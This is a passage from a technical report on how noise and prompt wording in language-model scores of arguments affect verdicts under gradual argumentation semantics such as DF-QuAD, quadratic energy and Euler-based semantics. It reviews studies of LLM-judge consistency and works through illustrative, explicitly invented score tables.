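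The builder should split the gap between the two sides as well as the individual scores. With a neutral root and no argument C, the verdict in the relapse case depends only on whether S scores at least as high as A. A prompt that raises both by 0.10 has a large effect on each score and none on the gap. A prompt that lowers S by 0.08 and raises A by 0.07 hardly changes the average score, but it can reverse the verdict. In these invented scores, prompt 2 does this to model X:

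| Model | Prompt | S in three runs | A in three runs | Gap S − A | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.61 | 0.10, 0.11, 0.09 | accept, three times |
| X | 2 | 0.62, 0.63, 0.62 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.68 | −0.05, −0.04, −0.06 | reject, three times |
| Y | 1 | 0.74, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.62, 0.61, 0.62 | 0.12, 0.14, 0.13 | accept, three times |
| Y | 2 | 0.66, 0.66, 0.67 | 0.64, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 | accept, three times |

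Model X's verdict depends on the prompt, even though its scores are equally consistent with prompts 1 and 2. With prompt 1, the gap stays between 0.09 and 0.11, so the verdict would look safe to someone who ran nothing else. With prompt 2, the option is rejected every time.

The twelve gaps average 0.05. The averages for the two prompts are 0.115 and −0.015, each 0.065 away from the overall average, so the prompts contribute a variance of 0.065², or about 0.0042. This is 84% of the total variance, which is about 0.0050. The models account for 12.5%, the interaction between model and prompt for 2%, and the repeated runs for just over 1%. These shares describe the twelve scorings in the table. Two prompts and two models are too few to predict the effect of another wording or another model.

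The split also helps a builder decide how to spend a limited number of requests. Suppose one model scores the arguments under p prompts, r times each, and the prompts are a random sample of reasonable wordings. The variance of the average gap is then

(variance between prompts) / p + (variance between runs) / (p × r).

Since the number of requests is p × r, fixing it also fixes the second term, and using more prompts then reduces the first. If the standard deviation is 0.09 between prompts and 0.01 between runs, the average over twelve runs of one prompt has a standard deviation of about 0.09, while the average over one run of each of twelve prompts has one of about 0.026. Some prompts still need at least two runs so that the builder can tell variation between prompts from variation between runs.

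### Two ways to count agreement

Test-retest agreement is how closely a judge's results match when it repeats a task under the same conditions. For verdicts, the simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two runs match. This percentage can be high just because one verdict is common. If two runs each accept 95% of options, independently of each other, they will still match in 90.5% of cases on average (0.95² + 0.05²).

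Krippendorff's alpha corrects for matches that would occur by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give its general form as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average disagreement between results for the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement expected after shuffling all the results among the items. Alpha is 1 when the runs agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers commonly regard 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

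For verdicts, a match counts as a disagreement of 0 and a mismatch as 1. Suppose two runs match in 92% of cases, so Dₒ is 0.08. If half of all verdicts are "accept", Dₑ is 0.50 and alpha is 0.84. If 95% are "accept", Dₑ is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and alpha is only 0.16.

For numerical scores, the disagreement between two results is the square of their difference, so alpha compares the noise with the spread of scores among the arguments. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the arguments' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, Dₒ is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, Dₑ is 2 × (0.20² + 0.05²) = 0.085, and alpha is 0.94. If the arguments are more alike, with averages that have a standard deviation of 0.05, alpha drops to 0.50 with the same noise. A builder could therefore obtain a high alpha by including some very strong and very weak arguments in the test. The verdict in a close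 case depends on how the noise compares with the gap between the two sides. Alpha doesn't measure that gap, so the standard deviation of the gap is more useful for judging close cases.

### How well model judges agree with themselves

Most of the evidence comes from models that judge other models' outputs. Judging whether a chatbot's answer is good is similar to judging whether an argument is strong, but not the same, and most of these models choose a label instead of giving a number.

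The largest study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in March and April 2026. For each judgement, a model chose the better of two answers to a question. Norman and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model samples its output, to 0, and turned off or limited built-in reasoning. They had 17 of the models repeat their judgements three to five times.

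Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, also used a temperature of 0. They combined 12 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 9B, with three prompts. Each combination judged 534 cases five times, giving yes-or-no verdicts on questions such as whether an answer encourages harm.

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B) three times each at a temperature of 0.6. Only Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, reports how often a numerical score on a fine scale stays the same. In that paper, two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each.

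| Study | Task | Form of the answer | Temperature | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Which chatbot answer is better (MT-Bench) | First, second or tie | 0 | Alpha from 0.888 to 0.992 |
| Norman and colleagues | Which answer is correct (JudgeBench) | First or second | 0 | Alpha from 0.840 to 0.979 |
| Biskupski and Kleber | Whether an answer is harmful, illegal, truthful and so on | Yes or no | 0 | At least 95.54% |
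| Tiwari | How good an answer is | 0 to 100 | – | Same score in all three runs for 97.3% and 92.3% of answers |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Whether a summary fits its source | Yes or no | 0.6 | Alpha from 0.326 to 0.788 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Which chatbot answer is better (MT-Bench) | First, second or tie | 0.6 | Alpha from 0.265 to 0.563 |

Norman and colleagues also swapped the order of the two answers, which should make no difference. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest agreement on MT-Bench, at 0.992, but it favoured one position, choosing it about 69% of the time. Swapping the answers changed 18.9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 36.7% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar but milder problem. These were the only two models with both an alpha above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10, meaning that they chose one position more than 60% of the time. Six other models had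 an alpha above 0.95 on MT-Bench, and swapping the answers changed less than 4% of verdicts for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. High agreement between runs therefore doesn't show how much a model's verdicts will change when the answers are swapped.

A model can also change many verdicts without favouring a position overall. When the order changed, GPT-4o mini changed 12.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, but its position bias was only 0.047 because many of the changes cancelled out. If a system asks a model to score several arguments in one request, its builder should therefore vary their order and count individual changes, since the average score for each position could show no bias even when many scores change. Norman and colleagues left splitting the variance among runs, cases and orders to future work.

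Tiwari's results show a different weakness of repeated runs, which is that they don't detect scores that are consistently wrong. LLaMA-3-8B nearly always repeated its score exactly, but its scores averaged 23 points higher than those of nine human raters, and their correlation with the human scores was only 0.275. The raters agreed closely with each other (average correlation 0.967). The scored answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, and both judges were small by current standards, so the size of the error may not carry over to newer systems.

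### Why the figures differ

Temperature probably explains much of the difference between the highest and lowest figures. Norman and colleagues found an alpha of 0.954 for Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench at a temperature of 0. Haldar and Hockenmaier found 0.265 for its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B, at a temperature of 0.6. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts differed and Haldar and Hockenmaier used only the 761 cases that had at least two human ratings. But Norman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which repeated verdicts matched more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0 and as little as 70% of the time at 1.

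Setting the temperature to 0 isn't necessarily the best choice for a builder, because the model then nearly always gives its most likely score, and repeated runs don't show how close it was to giving another. Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that turning off sampling also makes the judgements worse, but their evidence is weak. On the summaries, accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than in an average single sampled run, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three sampled runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

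Consistency also depends on the task. In Norman and colleagues' study, average test-retest agreement fell from 0.944 on MT-Bench to 0.913 on the harder JudgeBench, and the average share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers rose from 9.9% to 17.3%. Haldar and Hockenmaier also had their models rate summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly consistent on coherence and factual consistency but very inconsistent on fluency. Biskupski and Kleber's high figures come from yes-or-no questions, many of them fairly clear-cut, and from models that had already passed accuracy and formatting tests that eliminated 25 of the original 37.

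Larger models aren't reliably more consistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that newer and larger models tended to be more self-consistent. But Biskupski and Kleber found the small Gemma 2 9B more consistent than GPT-4o, and Norman and colleagues' most repeatable model was their smallest.

The choice of measure accounts for some of the remaining difference. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test on MT-Bench, Qwen3 had an alpha of 0.563 and gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3% of cases. Agreement between two runs would have been higher, because two runs have fewer chances to differ. Tiwari's measure requires an identical score out of 101 possible values, but this is less strict than it sounds if a model uses only a few round numbers.

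### Small changes of wording

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether trivial changes to a prompt affect numerical ratings. They added typos or line breaks, or replaced a few words with synonyms, and had seven models rate texts and images at a temperature of 0 on scales with two to eleven points. In educational testing, where item response theory comes from, it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here it separates the quality of a text from the way a particular prompt turns quality into a rating.

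The method assumes that each text has a hidden quality θ, which is the same under every version of the prompt. Each version has its own sharpness a and its own threshold bₖ for every rating k. The probability that a text receives a rating of at least k is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ))).

Choi and colleagues measure how widely the hidden qualities of texts with the same rating vary. They do this for every version of the prompt, then divide the standard deviation of the results by their mean. This ratio is 0 if all versions group the texts equally tightly, and they consider anything below 0.10 acceptable.

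No model met this standard on every criterion. GPT-4o's figure was 0.05 or 0.06 for the relevance, factual consistency and fluency of summaries, but 0.29 for their coherence. GPT-4o mini's was 0.04 for relevance and 0.92 for factual consistency. Judgements of images were much less stable, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's figure was at least 1.00 on all six image measures. More detailed instructions often made scores more stable. They reduced GPT-4o's figure for the naturalness of dialogue from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking it to reason first reduced the figure to 0.01. But the same request made GPT-4o mini less consistent on all five dialogue criteria, so a builder can't assume that reasoning stabilises the scores.

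These figures do not measure how far the ratings moved. A good result, like a high correlation, doesn't rule out that the ratings all shifted together, and a builder who needs to know the size of that shift has to compare the scores directly.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of grading?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have exaggerated how sensitive models are to wording. Many benchmarks grade answers with rigid rules, so a correct answer in an unexpected format counts as wrong. A new prompt can change the format of an answer without changing its content. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 different prompts, and compared rule-based grading with grading by another language model.

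Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across prompts under rule-based grading, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation was only 0.005 when a language model graded the same test. The two methods gave similarly stable results on mathematics problems, where the grading rules already recognised equivalent expressions. Human graders largely agreed with the grading model.

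Hua and colleagues make a good case that average accuracy is more stable than earlier work suggested, but individual answers were less stable. When people graded the answers to a sample of 300 questions, 73% of the questions kept the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 prompts. On the hardest set, 52% did. A stable average may be enough for comparing models on a benchmark, but a family waiting to hear about a relapse depends on the answer to a single case.

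The argument applies to scores as well as answers. A model may write the same opinion as "0.7", "70%" or "7 out of 10", and a program that misreads one of these will report variation that the model didn't produce. A builder should inspect the raw answers before attributing a change to the model. But if the program reads every number correctly and S still falls from 0.70 to 0.62 under a new prompt, misreading can't explain the drop and better grading won't reverse it.

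### Moral judgements

Moral questions have no agreed answers, so researchers can measure only whether a model's verdict stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the most detailed study. It used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, run at a temperature of 0.4, decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. They could also give no verdict.

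Van Nuenen and Sachdeva first ran the original dilemmas three times. The three verdicts were not all the same in 3.9% of cases for GPT-4.1, 6.2% for Claude, 9.8% for Qwen and 13.4% for DeepSeek. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then had another model edit the texts without changing the underlying conflict, and compared each new verdict with the majority verdict from the original runs.

- Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts.
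- Short remarks meant to sway the judge, such as a mention that friends blamed the narrator, flipped 10.8%.
- Retelling the story from another point of view, either in the third person or in a first-person version without the forum's jargon, flipped 24.3%.

They attribute most of the flips under surface edits to ordinary noise, because 7.5% lies within the range of 4% to 13% for repeated runs. But 7.5% is the share of verdicts that flipped, whereas the range gives the share of cases in which three runs of the same text did not all agree. Suppose a case has two plausible verdicts and the model gives the rarer one with probability q. Three runs will fail to agree with probability 3q(1 − q). A fourth run will differ from the majority with probability q(1 − q)(1 + 4q(1 − q)), which is between one third and two thirds as large. On average, the three runs disagreed in 8.3% of cases, so running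 the original text again would flip about 3% to 6% of verdicts. Surface edits therefore probably add some instability, most clearly for GPT-4.1, which flipped 7.3% of its verdicts under these edits. Changing the point of view has a much larger effect than the noise on either measure.

The crossed design doesn't cover edits of this kind, because they change the text that the model judges. In an argumentation system, this would mean rewriting the case description or the arguments. A builder can measure the effect by adding several versions of each text as another factor in the design, but should keep this factor separate from the wording of the prompt.

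Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the text the same and changed how they asked for the verdict. In the standard version, the model gave its verdict and then an explanation. In a second version, it explained first. For a third, they moved the same instructions from beside the dilemma to the system prompt, a separate message that sets out how the model should behave. Across 1,200 texts, verdicts from two of these versions agreed only 67.6% of the time on average. On the 100 unedited texts in this set, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%.

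GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models in repeated runs, but moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 39% of its verdicts, compared with 11% of Claude's. In the variance split, this is a large prompt effect combined with a large model–prompt effect, neither of which was visible in the repeated runs.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the form of the request matters more than any of the edits, but their samples make this hard to judge. The smaller sample of 1,200 texts contained equal numbers of the four verdicts that assign or deny fault, while more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party. That verdict was also the most stable, so the smaller sample overrepresented fragile cases. The study's highest figure came from giving the models only the dilemma, with no instructions to reach a verdict, and 55% of verdicts then differed from the standard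 version. But another model had to infer those verdicts from free-form advice, and when two people did the same for 100 responses, they agreed on only 66.1%. Part of the 55% may therefore be the kind of grading artefact that Hua and colleagues describe.

Repeated runs were still useful for finding the cases whose verdicts were most likely to flip under an edit. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 dilemmas 15 times and calculated the entropy of each one's verdicts, scaled so that 1 means an even spread over all five verdicts. Cases with an entropy of about 0.05 had a 15% to 25% chance of flipping, compared with 35% to 55% for cases at 0.4. A builder with a limited budget could use a few repeats to choose which cases to test with more prompts, without treating the low-entropy cases as safe.

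*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) reports a smaller test with newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model gave yes-or-no verdicts on 100 scenarios, three times with its thinking mode on and three times with it off or at its minimum. The verdicts varied among the three runs in at most 7 of the 100 scenarios. Ten scenarios also had a reworded version, and every model gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine of the ten cases. These models seem steadier than the older ones in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, although the scenarios were different and ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

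Turning on the thinking mode changed the majority verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. With thinking on, Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens and Qwen used 2,639. If a provider changed the default setting, some moral verdicts could therefore flip even if the model stayed the same.

Agreement between the models was high overall, with an alpha of 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it. This depended on the 79 easier scenarios, in which all five models gave the same majority verdict without thinking. In the other 21, alpha without thinking was 0.08, close to chance, partly because Madur selected these scenarios for their disagreement. With thinking, alpha on the same 21 scenarios rose to 0.23, but the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from −0.05 to 0.36. Scenarios selected for unusual disagreement would also tend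 to show somewhat less of it in a second test, even if thinking had no effect.

### From verdicts to argument scores

Only some of this evidence concerns numerical scores. Tiwari measured scores from 0 to 100, Choi and colleagues studied ratings, and Haldar and Hockenmaier included one test with ratings from 1 to 5. The other results about judges concern categorical verdicts, as do all the flip rates for moral questions. We can infer little from such verdicts about the size of the noise in a base score. A model may still answer "yes" when its score falls from 0.90 to 0.60, but switch to "no" when it falls from 0.51 to 0.49. DF-QuAD would treat the first change as large and the second as very small.

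The moral studies also collected verdicts on whole dilemmas, whereas an argumentation system needs a strength score for each reason. Scores for single reasons could vary less, because each question is narrower. They could also vary more, because most people have more practice saying who was at fault than whether a request for confidentiality deserves 0.60 or 0.70, and models' training texts probably reflect this.

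None of these experiments rescored a fixed set of arguments inside an argumentation system and counted how many verdicts flipped. Zhou and colleagues came closest when they compared scoring methods, but they ran each configuration only once. The published figures can help a builder choose what to vary, especially the wording of the prompt and the position of the instructions, but the builder has to measure the noise on their own arguments, prompts and models.

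## What gradual semantics do to the noise

The semantics partly determines how much of the variation in the scores reaches the verdict. In the relapse case, argument C with a score of 0.20 overturns the verdict under DF-QuAD, but not under quadratic energy or Euler-based semantics. The latter two move the root less, but they aren't necessarily more stable, because a semantics that barely moves the root can flip the verdict just as often as one that moves it a lot.

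### Aggregation and influence

*Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (Potyka, 2018) builds on a scheme by Mossakowski and Neuhaus that splits a gradual semantics into two steps. The aggregation step combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into one number g, which is positive when support outweighs attack. The influence step then uses g to adjust the argument's base score v₀.

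For DF-QuAD, g is the pooled support minus the pooled attack, Vₛ − Vₐ. Each pooled value is 1 minus the product of the (1 − strength) terms on its side, so g lies between −1 and 1. The influence step is linear and moves the base score a fraction |g| of the way to 1 if g is positive, or to 0 if g is negative.

Quadratic energy and Euler-based semantics add instead of multiplying:

g = (sum of the supporters' final strengths) − (sum of the attackers' final strengths).

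This sum can be any size. Quadratic energy converts it into h = g² / (1 + g²), which lies between 0 and 1, and then uses h as DF-QuAD uses g:

- if g is positive, final strength = v₀ + (1 − v₀)h;
- if g is negative, final strength = v₀ − v₀h.

Potyka calls this influence function 2-max. The Euler-based function uses an exponential:

final strength = 1 − (1 − v₀²) / (1 + v₀eᵍ).

All three semantics leave the base score unchanged when g is 0. In the relapse case without C, each side has only one argument, so multiplying and adding both give g = 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. The root ends at 0.550 under DF-QuAD, 0.517 under Euler-based semantics and 0.505 under quadratic energy. Quadratic energy moves the root least because squaring makes a small g much smaller.

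### How far one score moves the root

Suppose a supporter's strength rises by a small amount δ under DF-QuAD. Pooled support then rises by δ times the product of (1 − strength) for the other supporters. The influence step multiplies this rise by 1 − v₀ if support outweighs attack, and by v₀ if attack outweighs support, where v₀ is the target's base score. All these factors lie between 0 and 1, so the target's strength rises by at most δ. Similarly, if an attacker's strength rises by δ, the target's strength falls by at most δ. A change in an argument's own base score is multiplied by 1 − |g|, where g is pooled support minus pooled attack, so its final strength changes by no more than its base score did.

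In a tree, an error has only one path to the root, and its effect there is its size multiplied by the factors along that path. A single error therefore never grows along the way, and the last link to a neutral root at least halves it. In the relapse case with C at 0.20, an error of 0.05 moves the root by 0.025 if it is in A's score, 0.020 if in S's and 0.0175 if in C's.

This guarantee holds only for trees. If one argument reaches the root by several paths, its effects add up. Suppose three supporters of a neutral root all score 0, and a fourth argument supports each of them. Raising the fourth argument's score from 0 to 0.05 raises the root's score by about 0.071. If a builder lets arguments share supporters, or links retrieved passages to each other as ArgRAG does, they can't rely on errors shrinking.

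The other two semantics usually pass on less. Under quadratic energy, h changes by at most about 0.65 times as much as g, and hardly at all near g = 0. Under Euler-based semantics, a link passes on at most a quarter of an error, but errors in an argument's own base score can grow, even in a tree. An argument with a base score of 0 stays at 0 whatever supports it. If it is wrongly scored 0.05 and its supporters' strengths add up to 2, it ends at 0.27, more than five times the original error.

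*Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of sensitivity as a gradient, the change in an argument's final strength divided by a very small change in another argument's base score. It also applies the gradient to the difference in final strength between two options, which matters when a system picks the strongest option. In the paper's example, a classifier decides whether an animal is a zebra or a horse. The argument "it has stripes" supports zebra and attacks horse, and "it is a herbivore" supports both. If every base score is 0.5, DF-QuAD gives zebra a final strength of 0.875 and horse 0.5.

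Raising the score for stripes by 0.10 adds 0.025 to zebra's strength and subtracts 0.05 from horse's, so the gap grows by 0.075. Raising the score for herbivore by 0.10 increases both strengths and changes the gap by only 0.025. Because an argument can affect the gap between two options more than it affects either option's strength, a builder who compares several options should measure how sensitive the gaps are.

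A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can be misleading about larger ones. Under quadratic energy, the gradient for C is 0 when C scores 0, so a check based on gradients would show no effect from C, even though raising C to 0.50 would overturn the verdict.

### Smaller movements, same flips

Suppose the scores of S and A each have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The gap S − A then has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.071, so it falls below 0 in about 8% of draws. With a neutral root and no C, all three semantics accept exactly when S scores at least as high as A, so their verdicts flip on the same draws.

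If S drops by 0.05, the root drops by 0.025 under DF-QuAD, about 0.008 under Euler-based semantics and less than 0.004 under quadratic energy. But the root also starts closer to the threshold under the last two. Comparing only the spread of final strengths would make quadratic energy look several times more stable, even though its flip rate is the same.

The flip rate depends heavily on the size of the noise. In the experiments on inference-time argumentation, direct prompting showed a standard deviation of roughly 0.11 across paraphrases. At 0.11, the verdict would flip in about 26% of draws.

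*From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* suggests that DF-QuAD may be less robust to noisy preferences because an argument scored near 1 can almost completely determine the strength of its target. It also reports that narrowing the range of base scores makes outcomes less decisive but more stable. Both observations are reasonable for strengths but don't carry over directly to verdicts. If a narrower range halved the gap between S and A and left the noise at 0.05, the flip rate would rise from 8% to 24%.

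Newer formulas don't avoid this problem either. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) proposes semantics that shrink g when both sides have many arguments, and proves that the new aggregate always has the same sign as the sum. If the arguments bear only on a neutral root and not on each other, the verdict therefore flips on the same draws as it does under quadratic energy and Euler-based semantics.

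The semantics begin to differ when C joins the graph, because C affects the verdict by weakening S. DF-QuAD lowers S to 0.56, below A's 0.60, while quadratic energy lowers it only to 0.673 and Euler-based semantics to 0.676. The DF-QuAD verdict flips when C's score crosses one seventh, so if a model scores in tenths, changing C from 0.1 to 0.2 reverses the verdict. The verdict flips at about 0.41 under quadratic energy and about 0.93 under Euler-based semantics.

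To estimate the flip rate with C, a builder can multiply each score's noise by its effect on the gap between S's final strength and A. Under DF-QuAD these effects are 0.80 for S, −0.70 for C and −1 for A. The standard deviation of the gap is therefore

0.05 × √(0.80² + 0.70² + 1²) ≈ 0.073.

The average gap is −0.04, so noise makes the gap positive in about 29% of draws. That figure comes from a linear approximation, which is good here because it omits only the product of the errors in S and C. The table gives the verdict for the average scores and the approximate share of draws that flip it, with noise of 0.05 in every score except the root's.

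| C's score | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| No C | accept, 8% | accept, 8% | accept, 8% |
| 0.20 | reject, 29% | accept, 15% | accept, 15% |
| 0.41 | reject, 0.3% | reject, 50% | accept, 25% |

DF-QuAD is the least stable of the three semantics when C is 0.20 and by far the most stable when C is 0.41. Each semantics is unstable near the point where its own verdict flips, so a builder can't choose the most stable one without knowing where the cases will fall relative to these points. The semantics can also give opposite verdicts on the same case, and choosing whichever flips least there would make the verdict depend on the noise.

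The linear approximation works for the gap but can fail badly for the root's final strength. Under quadratic energy without C, applying it to the root gives a flip rate of 24% instead of 8%. The curve is nearly flat at the threshold, so the root moves towards 0.5 more and more slowly as the gap closes, but the approximation assumes it moves at a constant speed.

### When the root has its own score

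Any net attack, however small, moves a neutral root below 0.5. A root that the model scores at 0.70 needs a stronger attack to fall below 0.5, and the semantics differ greatly in how strong that attack must be. The table also shows the reverse case, a root at 0.30 that needs support to rise above 0.5.

| Semantics | Net attack that brings a root at 0.70 to 0.5 | Net support that brings a root at 0.30 to 0.5 |
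|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Euler-based | 3.56 | 1.01 |

Euler-based semantics would need at least four strong, unopposed attackers to reject this root, since no argument can be stronger than 1. Potyka shows that it never lowers an argument below the square of its base score. The square of 0.70 is 0.49, so rejection is just possible, but the square of 0.71 is 0.504, so a root at 0.71 or higher stays accepted whatever arguments the model produces. Potyka also shows that Euler-based semantics treats attack and support unequally, which explains why a low root needs much less support than a high root needs attack. A system that used Euler-based semantics with an estimated root would tend to accept.

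Noise in the arguments' scores matters less when the root's score is estimated. In the relapse case with C at 0.20 and the root fixed at 0.70, noise of 0.05 in the three arguments' scores would flip the DF-QuAD verdict in about 0.04% of draws. But the root's estimated score is also noisy, and 96% of any error in it reaches the final strength. If it has the same noise as the other scores, the flip rate rises to about 0.5%, which is still low because 0.70 is far from the threshold.

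A root closer to 0.5 gives much less protection. If the model scores it at 0.55, the verdict flips in about 24% of draws when only the arguments vary. When the root's score varies too, the verdict flips in about 33% of draws, slightly more than the 29% for a neutral root. A builder who uses an estimated root should therefore score it repeatedly, with several prompts, before putting the same effort into the arguments.

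Qnt-Arg, a real example from *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, predicts the outcomes of recorded debates. A language model writes arguments from each speaker's point of view and gives every argument a base score and every link a weight that multiplies the argument's strength. A second model scores the predicted outcome directly, and this score becomes the root's base score. DF-QuAD then computes the root's final strength, and the method classifies the prediction as true if that strength is at least 0.5.

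In a debate about whether competitive sports should accept performance-enhancing drugs, the root claim is that the side in favour would gain more audience support. The claim was true, but the second model gave it only 0.385. Two of the generated arguments were rebuttals, each attacking an argument against the root on the grounds that emotional anecdotes might not convert undecided voters. With the original weights, the root ended at 0.5261 and was predicted to be true, but when the researchers set the weights of the two rebuttals' links to 0, it ended at 0.4918 and was predicted to be false.

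Two of the many numbers in the graph therefore decided the prediction. If the root's final score rises evenly with the two weights, it crosses 0.5 when they reach about a quarter of their original values, so they would have to fall a long way to flip the verdict. The root's own score has a much more direct effect. Working backwards through the DF-QuAD formula gives a net support of 0.174 without the rebuttals and 0.229 with them. The second model scored the root at 0.385, which needs a net support of 0.187 to reach the threshold. The two weights mattered only because 0.187 lies between those two values. With a neutral root, the final score would have been 0.587 or 0.615, and the prediction would have been true either way.

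Overall, though, Qnt-Arg was more accurate with the second model's score at the root than with a neutral root. Across 2,186 predictions from six sets of debates, it was right 78.4% of the time with the model's score and 74.8% with the neutral root. The arguments improved accuracy most when the second model's confidence was low. When that model had assigned a score of at least 0.80 to the predicted outcome or its opposite, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

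Link weights need not add much noise. If an argument has a strength of 0.70 and a link weight of 0.80, each with independent noise of 0.05, the noise in their product is about 0.053. A single score combining both judgements would be about as noisy if it also varied by 0.05. In the Qnt-Arg experiments, separate scores were more accurate than combined ones, at 78.4% compared with 76.7%.

### Many arguments on each side

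When the root is neutral and each side has several unlinked arguments, DF-QuAD multiplies together the shortfalls on each side, where an argument's shortfall is 1 minus its strength. The option wins if its supporters' product is no larger than its attackers' product.

A root close to 0.5 is poor evidence of an unstable verdict. Suppose five supporters score 0.70 and five attackers score 0.60. Pooled support is 0.998 and pooled attack is 0.990, so the root ends at 0.504. With independent noise of 0.05 in every score, the verdict flips in only about 0.1% of draws, compared with 8% for one argument on each side, where the root is 0.55. The errors of the ten arguments largely cancel out, while every pair adds to the supporters' lead. The flip rate is also about 0.1% under the two semantics that add strengths, although quadratic energy puts the root at 0.60. These figures assume independent noise,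 and a prompt that favours one side would shift all ten scores in ways that don't cancel out.

Noise in scores near 1 causes more trouble. Since DF-QuAD multiplies shortfalls, raising a score from 0.97 to 0.98 has the same effect on the comparison as raising one from 0.40 to 0.60, because both cut the shortfall by a third. In ArgEval's corrected verdict on the radiotherapy dose, the supporters would have won if the stronger attacker had scored 0.96 instead of 0.97. A model that scores most arguments above 0.9 is therefore a bad match for DF-QuAD, because the verdict depends on differences the model probably can't judge. When a semantics adds strengths, changing a score by 0.01 changes g by only 0.01 anywhere on the scale.

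A single argument with a score of exactly 1 determines the combined strength of its side. Alfano and colleagues give the example of an argument with two attackers and one supporter, all at 1. DF-QuAD pools each side to 1 and leaves the target at its base score. With a neutral root, the result is a tie, which is barely enough to accept the option. If the supporter's score drops to 0.99, the root falls to 0.495 and the option is rejected. Noise in one of the two attackers has no effect as long as the other stays at 1.

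Many weak arguments together can also settle a verdict. Potyka and Booth, in *Balancing Open-Mindedness and Conservativeness in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, object that many reviews calling a film's acting "okay" should not add up to the conclusion that it was great. Under DF-QuAD, nine supporters scored at 0.10 pool to 0.61 and defeat an attacker at 0.60. If strengths are added instead, seven are enough. If a new prompt led the model to score these supporters at 0.05, the nine would pool to 0.37 under DF-QuAD and lose. A builder can reduce this risk by removing arguments below a minimum score, but arguments near that minimum may then be kept in one run and removed in the next.

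### Graphs with cycles

If arguments attack or support each other in a circle, the calculation has no leaf to start from. The usual procedure begins with the base scores and recalculates every strength at once, repeating this until the strengths stop changing, which may never happen.

Potyka shows that the strengths are guaranteed to converge if a number λ is less than 1. To find λ, each argument's number of incoming links is multiplied by the steepest slope of the influence function, and λ is the largest product in the graph. For DF-QuAD, the steepest slope is the larger of v₀ and 1 − v₀. When λ is less than 1, the update is a contraction, which means that each round shrinks the distance between any two sets of strengths to at most λ times what it was. The strengths therefore converge to a single final set. With λ = 0.7, twenty rounds bring them within 0.001 of it.

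The same condition limits how much a cycle can amplify noise. Suppose no base score is wrong by more than δ. Under DF-QuAD or quadratic energy, each round adds at most δ of new error and passes on at most λ times the old error. The total is at most

δ(1 + λ + λ² + …) = δ / (1 − λ).

The bound is 3.3 times the original error when λ is 0.7 and 20 times when λ is 0.95. The bound for Euler-based semantics must be looser because errors in an argument's own base score can grow even without a cycle.

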